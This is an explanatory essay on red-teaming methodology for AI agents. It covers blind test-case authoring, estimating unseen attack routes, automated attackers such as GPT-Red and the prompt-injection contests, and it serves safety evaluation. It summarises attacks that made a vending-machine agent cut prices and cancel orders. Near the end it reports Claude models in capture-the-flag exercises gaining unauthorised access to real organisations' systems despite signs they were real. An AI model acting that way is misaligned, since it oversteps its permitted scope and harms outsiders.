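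Changing what the model learned from the attacks had a clearer effect. When He and colleagues added training in which the model first checks whether its next action follows from the user's request, average attack success on the five families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in 27.5% of its cases, down from 40.0%. Like Anthropic's better-reasoned answers, this training taught the model a reason for resisting an attack, one that also applies to attacks built from other templates.

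## Cases written blind by a second author

Cases held out from the developers still follow the routes their author thought of. A second author's cases make a better held-out set, unless that author read the existing suite to learn the format or knew which safeguards the agent had. Either kind of knowledge makes the new cases more likely to resemble the old ones.

To avoid copying the existing cases, the second author writes new ones from a description of the hazard, without seeing the existing cases, the safeguards or earlier results. The developers must not see the new cases before the test either, because a good result might then only mean that they had prepared for those cases.

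### A protocol for the refund agent

The shop could organise a blind test as follows:

1. The team describes the hazard as an outcome, for example "the shop pays a refund to someone who is not owed it". It also fixes the grading rule, which compares each payment with a record of who was owed the money.
2. It recruits authors whose experience differs from the first author's, such as a fraud investigator and a database administrator.
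3. It gives them the hazard description, the grading rule, a list of the agent's tools and a fictional shop whose records they can change. They may not see the existing cases, the safeguards, earlier results, any list of known routes or one another's work.
4. The authors write their cases separately and note which route they intend each case to follow.
5. A reviewer checks whether each case could lead to a wrong refund in a shop without safeguards, and whether the grader would recognise that outcome. The reviewer does not know how the agent performs on the case.
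6. The team freezes the cases, the grader and the agent, and decides how many attempts to make at each case.
7. It runs the set once and records every result.
8. Two people sort the old and new cases into routes, without knowing who wrote a case or whether the agent passed it. The team then compares the routes.

Being able to change the records matters because an author who thinks of two customers with the same name has to be able to create them. The final comparison can have four results:

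| | Agent blocks the attack | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Route already in the suite | The repair works on another author's version | The repair may depend on the old cases' wording or setting |
| Route missing from the suite | The safeguard covers more than the suite showed | The suite missed a real weakness |

A blind author cannot target safeguards they haven't been told about, so some blind cases will be weak attacks. Nakash and colleagues' automated attacker did better than conventional methods partly because it had access to the company's rules. The shop therefore still needs attacks from people who know how the agent works.

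### What can spoil the blinding

A hazard description can reveal the expected route to the second author. "An impostor must not talk the agent into a refund" specifies impersonation, while "the shop must not pay anyone who is not owed the money" leaves the method open.

MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, mostly uses the open kind of description in its safety test for chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025) defines 12 hazard categories by what an unacceptable response contains, enables or encourages. Under privacy, for example, a response is unacceptable if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, and the definition does not mention how a user might obtain that information.

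AILuminate also has separate practice and hidden prompts. Hiding prompts makes it harder to tune a chatbot to them, and a developer could use the two sets to measure a held-out gap. But it does not blind the prompt authors. Both sets follow the same standard, which also describes the personas to test, and version 1.0 allows only one prompt and one reply per conversation. Neither set can include an attack that builds up over several messages, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

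Instructions can also be too complete. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a study of German constitutional court decisions, describes a check in which an AI agent rebuilt the study's test data from the raw annotations and a written procedure, without the researchers' code or the finished data. The agent reproduced all 2,200 records exactly, which the researchers wanted because it showed that the procedure left nothing to judgement. A red team should copy their clear list of what the agent received and what they withheld, but its own instructions should leave the second author room to produce something different.

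Shared training is harder to remove, because two people who learned from the same course or public list of attacks may write similar cases without seeing each other's work. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that even people with no common source will tend to miss the same difficult routes. A language model used as the second author may have seen a published suite during training, so a team should choose a model whose training data ends before the suite came out.

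Reviewers can bring back the old expectations by rejecting unfamiliar cases. A reviewer who thinks of fraud as lying may decide that a case about an honest customer who shares the account holder's name is not a proper attack. Suppose the blind authors write 40 cases on familiar routes and ten on new ones, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the familiar cases and 60% of the new ones. The final set contains 36 familiar cases and four new ones, so the share of new routes falls from 20% to 10%. The team should keep the rejected cases, record the reason for each rejection, and have someone else check a sample of them.

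Repeated use gradually makes a blind set part of development, even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose the shop tries ten versions of its agent on 100 independent blind cases and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate. If every version really fails 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chosen version will appear to fail only about 14% of the time. The shop would need fresh cases to measure that version's failure rate without bias.

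### An AI system that rebuilt expert tests

*AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do the work of expert test authors. GPT-5 wrote new tests for the 28 scenarios in BaxBench, a benchmark that runs AI-written programs and attacks them. Security experts had written the original tests.

GPT-5 wrote functional tests from each scenario's description and tried them on sample programs from four models. It then looked for possible weaknesses and wrote an attack for each. The system kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a secure one. GPT-5 made one of these versions by adding or fixing the weakness from a description, without seeing the attack's code, so it could not tailor the change to the attack.

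Von Arx and colleagues then ran the old and new tests on the same AI-written programs:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Programs on which the functional tests agreed | 80.9% |
| Scenarios with more thorough tests of the same weakness | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Scenarios with tests for additional weaknesses | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Programs that only the experts' tests marked as insecure | 164 of 2,227 |

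The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. In one scenario, where users can search files, both suites tested whether an attacker could reach files outside the permitted folder, but only the new suite tested whether an attacker could run commands on the server.

Some disagreements exposed faults in the original tests. One test of an image converter treated animation frame lengths as seconds, but the library reported them in milliseconds, so most correct programs failed. In another scenario, a misleading line in the specification led GPT-5 to write a faulty test. A second author can therefore reveal grader errors as well as missing routes, if someone checks which side is wrong.

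GPT-5 was only partly blind. It had no web search, and its training data ended before BaxBench's release. But it received a list of weakness types, sample tests from another application, helper functions and the code of the sample programs. It had no access to the experts' tests, so it could find new variants of a listed weakness or apply one to a scenario where the experts had not. But its tests would probably have missed any type of weakness not on the list.

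Access to sample code also led to the kind of narrow test that writing cases blind should prevent. One attack relied on a web address that a sample program offered but the specification did not require, so the attack could miss the same weakness in a program without that address.

The new suite's most common omission was a check for passwords stored as plain text. The experts had looked for these in the database, but GPT-5 never proposed doing so, even though it had a helper function for finding passwords there.

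In 74% of the 164 misses, GPT-5 had drafted an attack and then discarded it because it did not reliably distinguish secure programs from insecure ones within the permitted number of attempts. In 9%, GPT-5 had never considered the weakness, and in the rest, it kept an attack that did not work on the program in question. Developers who looked only at the finished suite would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 had overlooked most of these weaknesses.

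But keeping every draft would have let in faulty tests. One of the researchers inspected all 71 attacks that survived and found only one unsound. A team could instead give the discarded drafts to a human expert, who might be able to repair them.

The 39% figure for more thorough tests also relies on that researcher's judgement. In a separate review of 12 scenarios, four people rated 97% of the attacks as sound and agreed on 87% of them. They rated 71% as covering their weakness well, but agreed on only 23%. Experts evidently find it much easier to recognise a valid attack than to decide whether it covers enough of the weakness.

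Von Arx and colleagues also used two separate groups of models to build two sets of 40 new scenarios. The two sets ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (correlation above 0.9), and neither group did systematically better on the set it had helped to write. This suggests that the scenarios didn't favour the models that helped write them, but two sets can rank models alike while missing the same routes.

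Generating a new scenario cost less than $4 and reduced the human work from about three hours to 15 minutes. At that price, a team could afford several blind rebuilds with different models and instructions, and use the time saved to examine disagreements and rejected drafts.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8K

Earlier rebuilds of test sets tried to match the original closely, so that any fall in scores would show that models had adapted to the original. Recht and colleagues took new images for ImageNet from the same photo website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They still found it very hard to match the original's difficulty. When they used only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original.

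In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers per image judge whether it fitted its label, then chose new images so that the share of workers who agreed had the same distribution as for the originals.

A score from ten workers is partly luck. ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the unclear images from their set, but the new candidates still included many. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely to be an unclear image that had been lucky. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new set ends up as a mixture:

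share that matches the original images = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

share that resembles the unfiltered candidates = *k*/(*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of workers per image, and *k* depends on how image quality varies among the candidates. With the paper's illustrative value of *k* = 4, 29% of the new set would resemble unfiltered candidates with ten workers per image, and 9% would with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers accepted an original image's label, compared with 80.7% for a new image. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

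A red team could make the same mistake if it matched blind cases to old ones by how often they succeeded in three trial attacks. If most of the blind candidates were weak, many of the high scorers would have succeeded by luck. The new set would then be easier for the agent to resist than it looked, and the measured held-out gap would be too small. Running both sets again after the selection would reveal the difference.

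Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems by human writers, to resemble the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

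The researchers checked that the old and new sets were equally difficult. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets. Because these models could not have trained on GSM8K, they provide a neutral baseline for measuring the gap in other models' scores between the old problems and the held-out ones.

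Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops (Spearman's *r*² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though in four newer small models. Its test found signs of memorisation on 21% to 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model. When the researchers kept the problems' wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operations, it found none in any model.

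This does not settle how much of the original drop came from memorisation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that GSM1k does not rule out all other explanations. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) counts GSM1k among the better kinds of comparison set, but notes that such sets are only approximately interchangeable with the originals and depend on how completely their makers matched the two.

GSM1k's writers were not blind, because each saw three GSM8K problems of the required difficulty before writing new ones. The new problems resembled the old ones so closely that people trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That was a success for a study of memorisation, but a red team that could not distinguish its second author's cases from the first author's would have little reason to expect the second set to reveal new routes.

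During quality checks, the researchers discarded 689 of 2,108 problems because a second person reached a different answer. This makes sense in arithmetic, where a disagreement usually means somebody made a mistake. But if a red team discarded every case where two reviewers disagreed about the harm, it could lose its most unusual cases.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but testing outside companies' models meant sending those companies the problems, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. A red team that tests a model on another company's servers should also hold back a few extra cases.

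### Estimating the routes that both authors missed

When two authors work separately, the overlap between their routes gives a rough estimate of how many routes both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a later catch. Software engineers also use it to estimate how many faults an inspection missed.

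Suppose two authors look for ways to make an agent reveal a customer's address. One finds eight routes and the other finds six, with four in common. The second author has found half of the first author's eight routes. If that author finds half of all routes, and has found six, there must be 12:

estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together they have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different routes, so an estimated two remain unseen. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version of the formula, due to Chapman, that also works when the authors share no routes:

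(8 + 1)(6 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1 = 11.6

With numbers this small, one decision about what counts as the same route can change the answer considerably:

| Routes in common | Different routes found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

The team should therefore define a route before it compares the lists.

Shared habits make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that the second author is as likely to find a route the first author missed as one the first author found. In reality, both find the easy routes, so their overlap is large and their search looks more complete than it is. If *f* is the chance that an author finds a given route, and both authors come from the same population, then for a large number of routes

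estimated total / true total ≈ mean(*f*)² / [mean(*f*)² + variance(*f*)]

Estimating the total number of routes from the overlap between two authors' finds tends to give too low a figure when some routes are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 routes, and each author has a 0.9 chance of finding each of ten of them and a 0.3 chance of finding each of the other ten. On average, each author finds 12 routes, nine of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. Together the authors have found 15 different routes, so only one seems to be missing, when in fact five are.

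Authors who avoid each other's ideas create the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* describes an earlier study that searched automatically for the same citations in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up by name, which implied that the searches had missed most of the citations. But a writer needs only one of these to cite something, so the low overlap partly reflected how people write. A red team would similarly overestimate how many cases it had missed if it told one author to write about deception and the other about database errors.

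Invalid cases inflate the estimate too. If the first author has found all ten real routes, and the second lists eight routes, only six of them real, the formula gives 10 × 8 / 6 = 13.3. The two lists contain 12 different routes, so by this estimate about one is still missing, when in fact none is. This is one reason to check validity before comparing the lists, although the check must not remove valid cases just because they are unusual.

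Shared habits are probably the main remaining bias if the authors worked separately, the cases are valid and the route definitions are sound. In that case, the estimate of two unseen routes in the address example is better read as a rough minimum than as a best guess.

### Routes that appear only once

A count of missing routes does not show how likely anyone is to use them. The Good–Turing estimate instead gives the chance that the next case will follow a new route:

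chance of a new route ≈ *s*/*n*

where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the number of routes that appear exactly once. If 40 authors each write one case about the customer's address, and four routes appear only once, the chance that another author's case will follow a new route is about 4/40, or 10%.

This works because a 41st case should be about as likely to be new as the last of the 40 cases in a random order, or slightly less likely. That last case is new if its route appears nowhere else in the set. Four of the 40 cases meet that condition, so the chance is 10%.

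The formula works only if the cases are independent draws. Those in the original refund suite are not, because they came from one author who kept returning to the same ideas. The suite has 25 cases on each of four routes, so no route appears only once and the formula gives a zero chance of finding a new route. Asking many authors for one case each avoids this problem, as long as they do not share notes.

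Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to software defects that users report during testing. They contrast this with earlier work on programs that test software with random inputs. The same formula applies in both settings, but with random inputs it measures only how likely the testing program is to find a new defect. Likewise, the 40 authors' cases can be used to estimate how likely another such author is to find a new route, but not how likely a real attacker is to use one.

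The estimate *s*/*n* is conservative only on average, although the researchers call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the true chance of a new defect averaged 27.7%. The estimate averaged 29.3%, but it was too low in 47% of the samples. A team that needs a safe upper bound should add a margin for random variation.

The margin matters most in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. One more meaning that appeared only once would have raised the estimate to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. The paper's method adjusts unstable estimates towards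 50%, but here it raised the estimate only to 20.4%.

The same reasoning applies when language models write the cases, because a model may know routes that it rarely mentions. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models, now old, to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, then used a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many new items further questions would reveal. The theorem experiment used 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems that the researchers could verify, out of an estimated 1,189, so about 41% had not yet appeared.

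The researchers say that models typically revealed only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but 21 of their 36 figures for theorems and diseases are above 50%. The estimates could still change which model looked more knowledgeable. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, more than GPT-4o, but its estimated total of 1,064 was lower than GPT-4o's.

A red team that chose between two models by the length of their first lists could therefore pick the one that would produce fewer routes overall. It would learn more by running each model many times in fresh sessions and counting the routes that appear only once. Even then, the estimate would cover only routes that the same model would produce with the same instructions, and would miss any that the model does not know or that the instructions lead it away from.

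## What outside attackers and real use reveal

In the experiments so far, researchers or developers chose who wrote the new cases. Contests and outside tests add attackers the developers did not choose, and real use adds circumstances nobody planned.

### An attacker that adapts to its target

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) worry in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to limited collections of known attacks. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. The defending models were varied and trained at the same time, so GPT-Red had to find new attacks as old ones stopped working.

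An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI considered new. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial training to resist prompt injection, but it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. Another research team independently found the same class at about the same time, so other attackers could have found it too.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public contest that were unlike its training tasks. The announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios and people did so in 13%. Part of that lead comes from trial and error. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single untested attack, and did much better when it could try attacks on the target first. The contestants could try attacks too, but they divided their effort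 unevenly between models and scenarios. Breaking more scenarios also doesn't require finding more routes, since one route may work in many of them.

The results for GPT-5.6 show what a stored suite can miss:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Stored attacks that people wrote for the contest | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Just under 4% |
| Strong attacks, tasks and domains held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

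A developer who reran only the stored attacks would have seen a perfect score. The second row is the best comparison because it keeps the scenarios and changes the attacks. Its result may overstate the danger because the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products. It may also understate the danger, since GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. The third row includes some labelling errors, and OpenAI deliberately picked hard attacks for part of it.

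After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, making the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Without a record of the tests the agent had passed beforehand, we can't tell whether its developers overlooked the attack route or tested it badly.

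In another trial, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten held-out tasks. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. If the developers had used only GPT-5.5, they would have learned about the easy failures but might have assumed the hard tasks were safe.

GPT-Red has some of the same limits as someone who writes test cases. OpenAI chose its goals and training tasks, and usually the place where it could insert an attack. It has had less training with images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teams. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it built both the attacker and the model that now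 resists it.

### Public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran the contest behind that comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

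The number of successful attacks kept rising in step with the number of attempts, so the contestants do not seem to have run out of attacks. They may still have used few routes. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted as new. Some strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

The organisers also fixed the agent's task, the place for the planted text and the harmful action contestants had to aim for. In a contest like this, hundreds of people write the inputs, but a few people choose the hazard and the setting.

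*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that attacks that beat more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. If a developer builds a test suite from attacks that beat a weak model, a stronger model may pass it easily and still fail against attackers who target it directly.

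A much larger contest in November 2026 shows how unevenly skill is spread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, with rates from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. Only 1,179 participants (26%) had any success. If a developer had picked five participants at random, there would have been a 22% chance (0.74⁵) that none of them had succeeded. A small outside team may therefore find no failures only because it lacks someone skilled enough to find them.

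Gray Swan also has 17 benchmarks whose items it keeps private, and it draws attacks from its contests, which add ideas from outside the company. But its own researchers design the benchmarks. As with AILuminate's hidden prompts, keeping a benchmark's items private does not help with a hazard or setting that its designers overlooked.

Gray Swan sells testing to the developers whose models it ranks. In *Test Safety at Scale*, it promises to uncover "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't", and a contest without successful attacks would be poor advertising. AI developers helped sponsor the earlier contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. However, programs checked for the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, which made it harder for anyone's interests to influence the grading.

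### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how much an expert adds to a random search through known attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

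| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But they did best in the same fields as the random attacks (a correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and field). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weaknesses but found no new kinds.

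If that were true in general, a lack of skill would matter more than failing to cover some routes. But the expert had little chance to find a new kind of weakness in this experiment, because both sets of attacks used the same 67 building blocks. The correlation is also calculated across fields, and two attacks in the same field can follow different routes.

The other two models may have universal attacks that the sampling missed. Finding none in 1,000 random draws puts the upper bound on their share at about 0.3%, which allows for as many as 300,000 among 100 million combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal attack on either model, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. Neither figure covers attacks that adapt to the target's replies, as GPT-Red's do, because Timm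 and colleagues excluded them as too expensive.

FAR.AI hopes its ranking will push developers to invest in safeguards, and it also does paid consulting for AI developers. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of total revenue.

Automated testing services may share blind spots too. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four of them in *GreyZone* on 46 scenarios in ten applications that other people had built. The services had success rates between 21.0% and 25.4%, and together they broke 18 scenarios. If their successes had been independent, we would expect at least 28 (46 × (1 − 0.79⁴)), so they evidently tended to break the same ones. In the unbroken scenarios, the agent may have resisted, or the services may never have reached its weakness.

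This doubt remains even with skilled testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an easy break-in proves defences are weak, but that a real attacker may succeed where a realistic simulated attack failed.

### An exercise that reached the real internet

All of these tests used designed scenarios, but in 2026 a misconfiguration put Claude models in a situation nobody had planned. Anthropic was running capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

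The exercises assumed a closed simulation, in which a model could not harm outsiders. Anthropic says in its September 2026 assessment that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. In particular, it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

The misconfiguration only partly explains the incidents. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later reran parts of the most serious incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model, Claude Mythos 5, did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents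 to reckless behaviour and biased reading of the evidence. If that is right, the earlier tests had failed to reveal how severe this weakness in the model was.

One such case shows that a situation missing from a suite can lead to real harm, but not how often suites have such gaps. All four incidents came from exercises by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but that collection is too mixed to yield a meaningful rate. Real failures can also go unnoticed, as the fourth incident did in the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts.

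Anthropic has since added a test based on the most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems. It also expects its tests to have other gaps. Anthropic is judging its own models, and it uses the incidents to argue for slower AI development, which it already favours. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

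### Why developers keep written suites

Developers can use a written suite for regression testing and compare the results with last month's, but nobody can repeat a contest among outside attackers exactly, because the participants change and learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. Developers can also add outsiders' successful attacks to the suite, much as the *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends.

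Familiar routes are also worth testing because attackers use them. FAR.AI broke two of the four models it tested with combinations of mostly public techniques, some of which a person could find in about 15 minutes.

Suppose the refund suite's four routes carry 90% of real attacks, or 22.5% each, and the other six routes share the remaining 10%. The agent that stopped 40% of attacks when all ten routes were equally common now does much better:

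share of attacks stopped = 4 × 22.5% = 90%

The shop would also be right to concentrate on the familiar routes, because if one of them reopened, another 22.5% of attacks would succeed, while closing one of the other six would stop only 1.7%. With 1,000 attempts a year and $40 per wrong refund, the six open routes would cost the shop $4,000 a year, perhaps less than it would spend looking for them.

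The 90% is an assumption, however. The shop could estimate the true figure from its fraud records, but those contain only the attacks somebody noticed.

### When attackers change routes

The weights also describe what attackers did before the repair. Suppose a share *a* of the attackers whom the agent blocks try once more, and pick one of the other nine routes at random. Six of those nine are open, so

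share of attackers who succeed = 10% + 90% × *a* × 6/9

| Blocked attackers who try again | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A quarter | 25% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 70% |

If blocked attackers instead choose by habit, favouring familiar routes as strongly as before, only 13% of second attempts succeed. Even if all of them try again, the total success rate rises only to about 22%. The defence based on frequency of use can therefore hold when attackers simply keep trying, but not when they learn which routes are closed.

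Automated attackers make such learning easier. GPT-5.1 failed against almost 95% of attacks in a class that GPT-Red discovered, which was presumably very rare in real use while hardly anyone knew about it. Attackers can also copy one another. If one of the six open refund routes grew from 1.7% to 50% of attempts, and all other routes shrank in proportion, the agent would stop only 46% of attacks.

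The defence also assumes that harm adds up, so that stopping 90% of attacks prevents about 90% of the damage. This is roughly true of small refunds. It is false if the first success does most of the damage, as when an agent releases an entire customer database or a model helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands. If each attack independently has a 10% chance of success, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attacks = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

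If each attack has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% after ten attacks and 99% after 44. A system that blocked 99.9% of attacks would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attacks. To keep that chance below 1%, it could let through no more than about one attack in 100,000. If 1.7% of attacks used a route the system didn't block, the failure rate would be more than 1,000 times that limit, so the route's rarity would not justify leaving it untested.
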